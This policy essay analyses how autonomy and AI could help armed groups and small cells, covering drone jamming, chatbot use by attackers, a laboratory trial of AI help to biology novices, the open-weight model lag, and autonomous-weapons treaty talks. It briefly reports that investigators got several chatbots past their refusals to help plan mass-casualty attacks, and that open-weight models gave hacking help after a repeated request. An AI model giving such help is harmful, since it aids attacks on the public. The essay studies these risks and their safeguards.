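Autonomy would help an armed group most when it has too few good pilots. With suitable software, a few people might do the work of the 18 pilots at Gao. Autonomy would also help drones cope with jamming, as terminal guidance does in Ukraine.

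But Lyammouri and Milnes think that these groups lack drones more than skill. Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024, and a group with neither factories nor a state sponsor can't make nearly that many. Software can't supply more drones, explosives, or the fighters needed to hold a captured town. Bondar's estimate of hit rates in Ukraine suggests that it could help a group hit more targets with the few drones it has, but jammers are widespread in that war. In the Sahel, defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 incidents that Lyammouri and Milnes studied, so a group there would gain far less, at least until its enemies buy jammers.

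Some groups also have reasons to keep a person in control of their weapons. A cartel that avoids provoking the United States would not want a machine that might chase the wrong car across the border. Insurgents who depend on local people for food and recruits lose their support by killing them indiscriminately. These reasons are weakest for a group that attacks villages to spread fear, because it hardly cares if its weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter. Such a group might accept an autonomous drone too unreliable for any army.

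### Jamming, interceptors, sales controls and tracing

Most places that armed groups attack in the Sahel have no working defence against drones, so even simple measures should help. Lyammouri and Milnes simulated attacks on bases, mines, pipelines and towns, and found that giving soldiers smoke grenades and training in their use cut expected casualties by 17–25%.

Jamming works well against ordinary radio-controlled drones. In the same simulation, a site with an integrated defence system stopped about 90% of them. It stopped only 51% of drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which give off no radio signal to detect or jam. If half of 100 attacking drones used cables, about 30 would get through instead of 10. These figures come from a model rather than a battlefield, but there is little doubt that cables make drones harder to stop. An autonomous drone would also give defenders no radio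 control signal to detect or jam, and it would not need a cable.

Jamming therefore gives armed groups the same reason to automate their drones as it gives armies, and armed groups can jam each other too. CSIS describes a photograph of a Sinaloa Cartel member carrying a jammer that sells for about $100,000, so cartels may push one another towards autonomous drones even if the police never buy a jammer. Wide use of jamming would also disrupt civilian communications and air traffic. Armies should still buy jammers, since nearly all the drones they face today depend on radio, but they should buy other defences as well.

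Guns, missiles, nets and lasers can stop a drone whether or not anyone is steering it, but they struggle against large numbers. At Gao, a Russian missile system reportedly shot down 12 drones but failed against the second wave. American forces had brought down more than 300 drones near the Mexican border by early September, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA derrubou 300 drones do narcotráfico na fronteira com o México* (2026). That is about one for every 100 suspicious flights reported for the year, although the two counts cover different periods and some of those flights were probably innocent. Colombia's planned national shield against drones would cost $1.7 billion, according to Florida International University's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Policies and Efforts*, and could not protect every village.

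CSIS therefore recommends targeting the supply of drones. Most armed groups can't manufacture them, and one Chinese company, DJI, has about 70% of the civilian market, so pressure could be focused on a few suppliers. But civilian drones are ordinary goods that farmers and photographers also want. Nigeria strictly controls drone imports, but jihadists there smuggle them in across porous borders. Mexico requires owners to register any drone over 250 grams, but cartels presumably don't comply. Controls should work better on rarer and larger aircraft, such as the Chinese-made surveillance drone that the FLA adapted to attack an airport in February 2025.

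Tracing can make such controls more useful. Investigators who recover a drone or a receipt can look for the seller, and CSIS suggests that governments could hide tracking equipment in drones on their way to cartels. Tracing is still limited, though, and Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish where the Sahel's armed groups get their drones.

Governments could also track criminal drone operators, as War on the Rocks suggests, to cut off their groups' source of knowledge. If skill currently spreads between wars more than AI does, this is probably a better use of investigators' time than looking for smuggled AI, because trainers have to travel, need somewhere to stay and may talk to someone who reports them. Tracking pilots will be much less useful if software replaces their skill, since software can cross a border without those risks.

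## Could AI help a small group cause mass casualties?

Armed groups that attack with a few drones rarely kill more than a handful of people. The greater fear is that AI could replace the experts a small group would need to do something much worse, such as spread an engineered disease. Grey and Segerie write that one motivated person with AI might accomplish what used to take teams of experts and a lot of money. In the cases made public so far, attackers have mostly asked AI for things they could have found elsewhere. AI would give them more than that if it could help with the parts of an attack that have always been hardest.

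### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues divide the danger into three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often people outside government try to carry out a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the harm a successful attack does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 attempts a year, a quarter of them succeed, and each success kills 10 people. The expected toll is 50 deaths a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and changes nothing else, the expected toll rises to 100. That is probably too high, because people who try only because a chatbot made it easier are likely to be less capable than those who would have tried anyway. If only one of the 20 extra attempts succeeds, the expected toll rises to 60.

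Now suppose there are still 20 attempts a year and a quarter still succeed, but AI lets one successful attack in 100 kill 10,000 people. The average successful attack then kills about 110 people, and the expected toll rises to about 550 a year. An attack that kills 10,000 would happen about once every 20 years on average, with a 37% chance of going 20 years without one. A long period without such an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the danger was small.

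Kempkey and colleagues consider three ways AI and small wars could affect these factors. They use British intelligence analysts' probability scale, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%. Each cell in the table gives their judgement for the near term, then for a time when AI is more capable.

| | More attempts | More success | Greater severity | Confidence |
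|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills brought out of war zones | unlikely; unlikely | likely; highly likely | unlikely; realistic possibility | moderate |
| AI help with planning | realistic possibility; likely | realistic possibility; likely | unlikely; realistic possibility | moderate |
| AI help with coordination between groups | unlikely; realistic possibility | unlikely; realistic possibility | unlikely; realistic possibility | low |

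These are probabilities that a factor will rise at all, and Kempkey and colleagues warn against assuming that the rise will be large. A factor rated "highly likely" to rise could rise by 1% or by 1,000%. The judgements also assume that armed groups get hold of sufficiently capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not predict when that will happen. The table therefore can't be turned into a forecast. They are least willing to commit themselves on severity, which is the factor that could matter most.

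They are cautious about how severe an attack would be because knowledge has rarely been the only obstacle. They cite the American National Academies, which concluded that terrorists would need either a state's help or a failure of its controls to get a nuclear weapon. A chatbot can't supply the uranium. They add that today's AI agents can't get past the checks on chemical purchases or place a device in a guarded building.

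A small group can cause mass casualties without an exotic weapon. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers with knives killed nearly 3,000 people. Better planning alone could therefore make an attack deadlier, although the 2001 attack also needed pilot training, money and 19 people willing to die.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of what a private group can do with money, scientists and a wish to kill many people. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia. Estimates of its assets range from several hundred million dollars to more than $1 billion, and it may have spent about $30 million on chemical weapons alone. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, relied on trained scientists for the weapons work, including a chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, and a biologist, Seiichi Endo.

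From 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and it released the results several times in and around Tokyo. As far as investigators could establish, these releases killed nobody. The anthrax came from a harmless strain used in vaccines.

Aum was more successful with sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 its members used it to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people at the time or in the following months. More than 5,000 people went to hospital, though many were frightened rather than poisoned. The cult had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked properly. Members made the sarin for the subway in a hurry because they expected a police raid, and it was impure.

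A month later, Timothy McVeigh, with help from one main accomplice, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb that cost a few thousand dollars. Aum's scientists had spent years and far more money to kill far fewer people. A group that only wants to kill many people has good reason to avoid Aum's approach, and most terrorists have avoided it.

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a 2011 CNAS study. They found that hands-on skill mattered a great deal and that written instructions were a poor substitute. The cult's structure let it start large projects quickly, but secrecy and obedience to Asahara meant that few people could point out mistakes. The police did surprisingly little to stop it before 1995.

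Aum's failure is reassuring about weapons that require a factory, since AI would not have made the sarin plant work or given the cult more time before the raid. It is less reassuring about biological weapons. Endo had money and equipment but apparently did not understand why his weapons failed, and an AI adviser that knew more than he did might have told him. Even good advice would not have guaranteed success, since the Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people. Aum's case doesn't show how much such advice would have helped, because the cult never had it.

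### Attackers who consulted chatbots

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes several attacks and foiled plots that involved AI. On 1 January 2025 an American soldier shot himself and set off explosives in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program for information about explosives. The deadliest attack on the list killed 14 people in New Orleans, where the attacker drove a truck into a crowd, a method terrorists had used for years without AI.

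There are signs that both organised groups and individuals have used AI to prepare attacks. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies remove terrorist material, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). According to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, police in Montreal allege that a teenager suspected of planning a school attack may have used AI to plan it. A Bulgarian news report, *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове*, cites a GAO finding that AI reportedly helped someone plan a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026.

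None of this shows that the attackers needed the help. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, September 2025) found that terrorists had been slow to adopt AI. Wells knew of no public case in which it had given them a technique that was otherwise hard to get. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks.

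A manual, however, can't answer questions or explain why something went wrong, and a human expert who can might report the plot to the police. Kempkey and colleagues therefore argue that AI combines the flexibility of a human adviser with the secrecy of working alone. They overstate the secrecy, at least for commercial chatbots, because companies keep records. Investigators recovered the Las Vegas attacker's questions to ChatGPT.

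Companies also train chatbots to refuse requests for help planning attacks, but *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that Government Accountability Office investigators posing as ordinary users got such help from four leading chatbots. This is good evidence that determined users can get past the refusals. It is weak evidence about how many people would die, because nobody tested whether the plans would have worked.

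People who have nobody else to ask probably have the most to gain from a chatbot. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) reports that there were 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 and that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells. Such attackers are also the least likely to have a laboratory, money or helpers. AI seems more likely to help them carry out additional small attacks than to help them cause a catastrophe.

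### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers worry most about biology, because a contagious disease could kill far more people than the attacker directly exposed. AI models do very well on written tests of biological knowledge, sometimes better than experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps a beginner in a real laboratory.

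The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The AI developers' filters for dangerous questions were off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

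Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people less likely to succeed. So few people in either group succeeded that the result is statistically compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. With the low rates they found, they had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

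Combining all the tasks gives a slightly clearer picture. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this estimate after seeing that the main result was uninformative, which is a reason for some caution. Participants with AI also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of them reached the step than of those without AI. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without it.

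Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful source. This fits what Danzig's team found about hands-on skill, since a beginner learns more from watching someone handle equipment than from reading a description. People who used AI more did not do noticeably better. The models sometimes gave wrong answers, and novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong.

The trial's results may be a poor guide to what AI can do now. Most participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Newer models make fewer mistakes, some have special tools for biology, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used as a worst-case estimate.

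On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which a terrorist would have to get without attracting attention. They also did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project. The trial shows that in mid-2025 AI did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't show whether AI in late 2026 would help someone who already has some training. Such a person, like Aum's Endo, is more worrying than a beginner.

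Paper-based studies also disagree. Kempkey and colleagues note that a 2024 RAND study found no significant improvement in plans for biological attacks when people used AI, while a December 2025 RAND study concluded that models could guide users through the technical steps of making a weapon. The two studies used different methods and measured different things.

AI developers have had to decide on safeguards without knowing whether their models could help a small group cause mass casualties. They set thresholds in advance, such as a model being able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent that July,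 although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice this kind of help. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, says that several developers took such precautions in 2025.

"We cannot rule it out" is a much weaker finding than "it can", so these announcements do not prove that chatbots can already make anyone a bioterrorist. Hong's participants had access to Opus 4 without its filters and still mostly failed. Even so, the precaution seems reasonable to me because a safeguard on a hosted model inconveniences its users little, and an undetected mistake could kill thousands of people.

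### Models anyone can download

Safeguards of this kind work only while the developer controls access to the model. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it where no company keeps records. A developer's precautions therefore give the rest of the world time to prepare, but how much time depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), using an index that combines many tests of general ability. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests indicate, which would make it seven or eight months instead of four.

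Britain's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open-weight models rarely refused to help, and when one did, the testers usually got past the refusal by asking again.

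The gap may not keep shrinking. The open-weight models the institute tested had caught up with closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before closed models became much better at hacking that April. Later in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed far below the newest closed models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 still beat the previous open-weight leader, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

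AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking, so they don't measure biological knowledge. Epoch's index doesn't measure it either, but it allows a rough comparison with the models in Hong's trial. GPT-5, the highest-scoring of the trial's models that Epoch lists, scores 150. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6, which is about the same given the uncertainty in both scores. Whatever help the trial's models could give a novice, a model with similar general ability was therefore available without any safeguards less than a year later.

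### Could a drone swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

In 2018 Zachary Kallenborn and the political scientist Philipp Bleek warned that drone swarms could deliver chemical, biological or radiological agents. Kallenborn later argued that a large enough swarm of armed, fully autonomous drones would itself be a weapon of mass destruction, because it could kill thousands and could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a similar case in the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*. If drones need no pilots, an attacker can kill more people by buying more drones, without recruiting more followers.

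Paul Scharre replied in IEEE Spectrum that the film was unrealistic. He knew of no government mass-producing drones to kill civilians, thought that defences as simple as netting would stop many small drones, and doubted that terrorists could get them in such numbers. Russell and his colleagues answered that there was no good defence against a large swarm, and that once armies bought such weapons by the million, others would get them too.

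For now, Scharre's argument about terrorists is stronger. The attack on Gao in Mali needed an estimated two support staff per drone, in addition to pilots. Software could replace the pilots, but at that ratio an attack with 1,000 drones would still need about 2,000 support staff. That is probably an overestimate, since a larger operation can share staff, but even 200 people would be hard to hide. If half the drones got through and each killed one person, 500 people would die, but a group with enough members and explosives for such an attack could already do comparable harm without a swarm.

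A swarm that spread a chemical or biological agent would need far fewer drones, but its owners would first have to make the agent. Aum made and delivered its weapons badly. Drones might have helped with delivery, but they would not have made its anthrax dangerous. The cult bought a Russian helicopter, apparently to spray its weapons from the air, but never used it in an attack.

Russell's point about armies is harder to dismiss. Armed groups get little use from captured weapons that need trained crews, but a drone that finds its own targets might be nearly as easy to use as the Humvees that Islamic State captured in Mosul. If an army lost a depot holding thousands of these drones, a small group could acquire weapons it could never have built.

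## What restrains states and armed groups, and how well does it work?

Limits on armies' self-targeting drones would also help to keep these weapons from armed groups, which can capture them from a depot only if an army has stocked them there. The laws of war already restrict how armies may use any weapon, but no treaty specifically covers autonomous ones. Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to consider negotiating one, and gave themselves two more years. Earlier weapons treaties suggest that governments keep such promises mostly when they give up little by doing so, which is a bad sign for limits on drones that armies find useful.

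### The law that already applies

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and prohibits weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage". The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". Commanders must also take feasible precautions, such as calling off an attack when they learn that the target is civilian.

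Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules most fully. The United States and Israel never joined the protocol, but both accept that distinction and proportionality bind them as customary law.

Destroying a tank beside a block of flats may be lawful if the tank is shelling troops nearby, but is probably disproportionate if its crew abandoned it a week ago. The tank might look the same on camera in both cases. A commander who sends a weapon to search for tanks has to judge proportionality before knowing which tank the weapon will find or who will be next to it.

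Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapon, usually in secret, and no outside body checks the result. Only a minority of the protocol's members are known to hold such reviews regularly. The United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s as a matter of policy.

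A weapon that uses machine learning is hard to review. For example, a drone might circle over an area for 20 minutes and attack any armoured vehicle its classifier recognises. Suppose reviewers show the classifier 3,000 pictures of buses, tractors and lorries, and it mistakes none for an armoured vehicle. They can be about 95% confident that it makes this mistake less than once in 1,000 pictures, because a worse classifier would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. But this holds only if the pictures are independent and resemble what the drone will see in war. If all 3,000 came from 30 flights, the reviewers have something closer to 30 tests, and a classifier that is wrong almost 10% of the time could pass.

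Reviewers can also test whether the drone stays inside its area, stops after 20 minutes and obeys a recall order. They can't test disguises the enemy has not yet invented or next month's software, although they can demand a new review whenever engineers retrain the classifier. They can't test proportionality either, because a drone that correctly recognises a tank may still break the law by attacking it beside a school bus. They can only attach conditions, such as a ban on using the drone near towns, and rely on commanders to obey them. Article 36 reviews are therefore much better at stopping weapons that would be unlawful everywhere than weapons that, like most autonomous ones, are lawful in a desert but unlawful in a city.

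### Two more years in Geneva

The expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. Its text affirms that armies need human control and judgment to comply with the law, and it restricts weapons that can't comply. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the United States, Russia and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reviewers of a weapon that uses machine learning would want to measure most of those last four qualities. The United States and Russia also got the group to drop a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

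The convention's review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement, and RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*, says they wanted it finished within a year. The United States had proposed in October to spend five years on a non-binding agreement, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The News International's *'Killer robots'* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

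Russia seems to have obstructed the talks most. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Moscow was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine, so not all of its obstruction was about weapons. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which also relays *The Guardian*, says diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith but credited the Americans with looking for wording everyone could accept.

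The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate that gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to the conference's Swiss president in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations refused the word "negotiate", so the others settled for "develop".

The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. If each were 99% likely to accept a proposal, independently of the others, it would pass only 28% of the time. Wider support therefore achieves little unless the last few opponents also change their minds. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries in favour of new law at the previous review conference, where Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. Anews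 reports that campaigners counted more than 95 in 2026. Although support had more than doubled, the only result was a somewhat firmer plan to continue talks.

The exact number of supporters is uncertain. Antena 3 says European states were willing to accept a new protocol, but it also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. China's position is also hard to place. A French researcher quoted by Excélsior calls it deliberately ambiguous, because China favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured".

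No single country can block a vote in the UN General Assembly. On 29 October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee approved a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China and Iran. Support was almost the same as in 2023, when the committee approved its first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The 2026 resolution asks for much more than the 2023 one, which mainly requested a report. However, the United States, which has the largest military budget, had not voted against the earlier resolution.

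These resolutions aren't binding. Supporters could use the Assembly, or a conference of their own, to write a treaty without the opponents, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The cluster munitions ban still had some effect in the United States, where the last manufacturer stopped making the weapons in 2016, partly because of their reputation. But the US government still sent old stocks to Ukraine in 2023.

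### Is existing law enough?

Governments that oppose a treaty can make a good case. The laws of war cover every weapon, including those invented since the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions. They already prohibit weapons that can't be aimed and attacks with accurate weapons that would kill too many civilians. A treaty written now would define a technology that may have changed greatly by the time parliaments ratify it. It might also lead to more deaths, because a drone has no life to protect and can wait to confirm a target when a frightened soldier would shoot. Governments that ignore the present rules would probably ignore new ones too, so a treaty would restrict only the more careful armies.

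The United States also objects to international control. It voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US complaint that the text risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the present rules set out what a commander must achieve but not how to achieve it with a machine. No rule specifies how long a drone may search or how large an area it may cover, so each army decides for itself in a secret review. Responsibility is also unclear. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, so if a commander launches a weapon in good faith and it destroys a bus, perhaps nobody is guilty. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the ICRC contrasts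 these weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. The supporters' best precedent is mines. The rule of distinction always applied to them, but they maimed civilians for decades, and reported casualties fell substantially only after most states had banned them.

Existing law can be used to condemn the worst attacks, and the UN mission that investigated the Minab school strike found grounds under it to believe a war crime had been committed. It is much weaker at preventing such attacks, because it lets each army set its own limits. A new treaty can influence manufacturers, allies and officers who care about their reputation, even if bad governments cheat, as they do with any law.

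A treaty on autonomous weapons is unlikely to prevent most of the harm that drones do now. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a UN report that drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of the year. Some of these drones were semi-autonomous, and such a treaty would not restrict them. It also would not restrict the software that recommended targets in Gaza and Iran, unless governments restore the human check that was cut from the experts' text.

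### Humans and nuclear launch decisions

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not publicly made an equally clear promise.

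A General Assembly vote in 2025 seems to contradict this. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons voted against it: the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea.

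Their votes don't show that they plan to automate a launch. The resolution covers whole communications networks as well as the final decision, and it presents human control as a temporary measure until the world gets rid of nuclear weapons, which these governments don't want to be rushed into doing. Nobody could check their promises, since no state will let a rival inspect its launch software. These governments may still keep their promises, because most leaders have little to gain by giving up the decision to launch. The exception is a leader who fears dying before he can retaliate, which is the problem Perimeter was meant to solve.

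The promises also barely cover warning software. If a program rates an attack as 98% certain and a president has ten minutes to respond, he formally keeps control, but automation bias may determine his decision.

### Why earlier limits held or failed

In October 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. China was already offering one for sale, and the American army was developing another, which it cancelled that month. No army is known to have used such weapons widely since. The ban has no inspectors, but armies gave up little by accepting it, because a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot him. They also kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, because the ban covers only weapons designed to blind permanently. The CCW's members can therefore reach agreement under the consensus rule when the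 weapon matters little.

The rules for submarines failed because they were too demanding. Under agreements of 1930 and 1936, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until it had put the crew and passengers in a place of safety. The rule was clear and the sinkings were visible, but a submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its main protection, and it has no room for prisoners. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made giving a warning even more dangerous. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, against orders. Germany lifted its restrictions step by step over the following months. The United States had also accepted the rules, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

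Most states agreed in 1925 not to use poison gas, but they could still make it, and many reserved the right to use it in retaliation. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe had large stocks of gas but almost never used them on the battlefield, although Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its camps. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its advisers wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Iraq later used it against Iran and against Kurdish civilians. None of these victims could retaliate effectively when the attacks began. Fear of retaliation seems to have protected armies that could retaliate, but the law did little to protect anyone else. A 1993 treaty added inspectors, who verified the destruction of the last declared stockpile in 2023. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 but then used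 chemical weapons again.

The biological weapons treaty of 1972 bans possession as well as use, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. Inspection would be difficult because a plant that makes vaccines can resemble one that makes weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching cheats. Most countries have probably complied with the treaty because most armies don't want a weapon that can infect their own soldiers.

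A treaty can also hold for decades and then fail when members feel threatened. Several European countries found it easy to give up anti-personnel mines while they expected peace, but Al-Monitor (2026) reports that they have recently left the treaty banning them because of Russian threats.

### Applying this to autonomous weapons

Limits have held best when the weapon had little military value, it was clear what was banned, members could verify compliance, and a member that cheated could expect others to respond in kind. No treaty needed all four conditions. The table shows rough estimates of how well four possible limits would meet the first three.

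| Possible limit | Military value lost | Clear line? | Can rivals check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine decides on a nuclear launch | low for most states | fairly clear | no |
| No weapon without either recall or built-in limits | low | fairly clear | partly, from wreckage and tests |
| No weapon that searches for people | high at the front, lower in cities | fairly clear | rarely |
| No autonomous weapons at all | very high, since it includes ships' defensive guns | disputed | rarely |

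The second limit would ban most weapons that would count as hostile without limits. Few commanders want such a weapon, so the limit could hold for the same reason as the ban on blinding lasers, but it would also change little. The exception is cyber operations, where an agent that is hard to recall may be useful.

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control. Banning those that target people would protect civilians much more than banning weapons nobody wants, but armies would have to give up more. Soldiers on foot are among the main targets of small drones in Ukraine, and an army short of drone pilots won't easily give up software that could find those soldiers. The ban would also leave gaps, since a drone that attacks only trucks still kills their drivers.

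Reciprocity works badly for autonomous weapons because cheating is hard to detect. Soldiers can recognise a gas attack by its smell and their injuries, but they can't tell whether a pilot or a program steered the drone that hit them. Each side could suspect the other of cheating and use that to justify cheating first. Armies could keep protected records of who selected each target and show them to investigators after a disputed attack. These would help an honest army prove its case, but nobody could force a dishonest one to hand over accurate records. Governments may do better with limits that outsiders can check, such as keeping these weapons out of cities.

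### Keeping weapons and AI from armed groups

Armed groups are also bound by the laws of war, and a few dozen have signed pledges against anti-personnel mines through Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation. Groups that want recognition have a reason to sign, but many others don't, so most efforts try to limit what weapons groups can get. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, says that autonomous weapons are already easy for criminals and other groups to buy or build. She may be right that the parts are easy to get, but there is no verified case of such a group using a weapon that searches for its own targets.

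Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to prevent armed groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also covers uncrewed vehicles specially designed to deliver them, so it would apply to a drone built to spray nerve agent but not to a shop-bought drone carrying a grenade. It doesn't mention AI. A committee collects reports on what governments have done but can't punish those that do nothing, and some poor countries have few people to inspect laboratories or cargo. The resolution doesn't require any government to give up its own weapons, so countries that compete over military AI can still support it.

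Export controls depend on governments cooperating. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate controls on arms and related technology, but each decides on its own exports, and China and Iran aren't members. Software that recognises trucks can run on a small computer costing a few hundred dollars or less, which no customs service could keep from armed groups for long. American controls on advanced AI chips, in force since 2022, are aimed mainly at China and are part of the rivalry between the two countries. Export controls are also useless when the exporting government wants an armed group to have the weapon, as Iran did with the Houthis.

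Developers could withhold the weights, or trained parameters, of their most capable models. It is too late to do this for simple image classifiers, which are already free to download, but it could delay access to models that give dangerous biological advice. Its success depends heavily on whether rival states racing to develop AI also show restraint, because a company that holds back a model improves safety little if a foreign competitor releases a similar one four months later. In January 2025 the American government issued a rule to control exports of the weights of some closed models, but it exempted open ones, and the next administration withdrew the rule that May. That administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release open-weight models, partly so that the world would not rely on Chinese ones.

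Safeguards on hosted models, such as refusals and account monitoring, depend less on this rivalry. The Pentagon demanded freedom for its own lawful uses of AI, and no government gains when a chatbot helps a terrorist. But competition can weaken these safeguards if companies release models before testing them properly, and a determined user can switch to an open-weight model.

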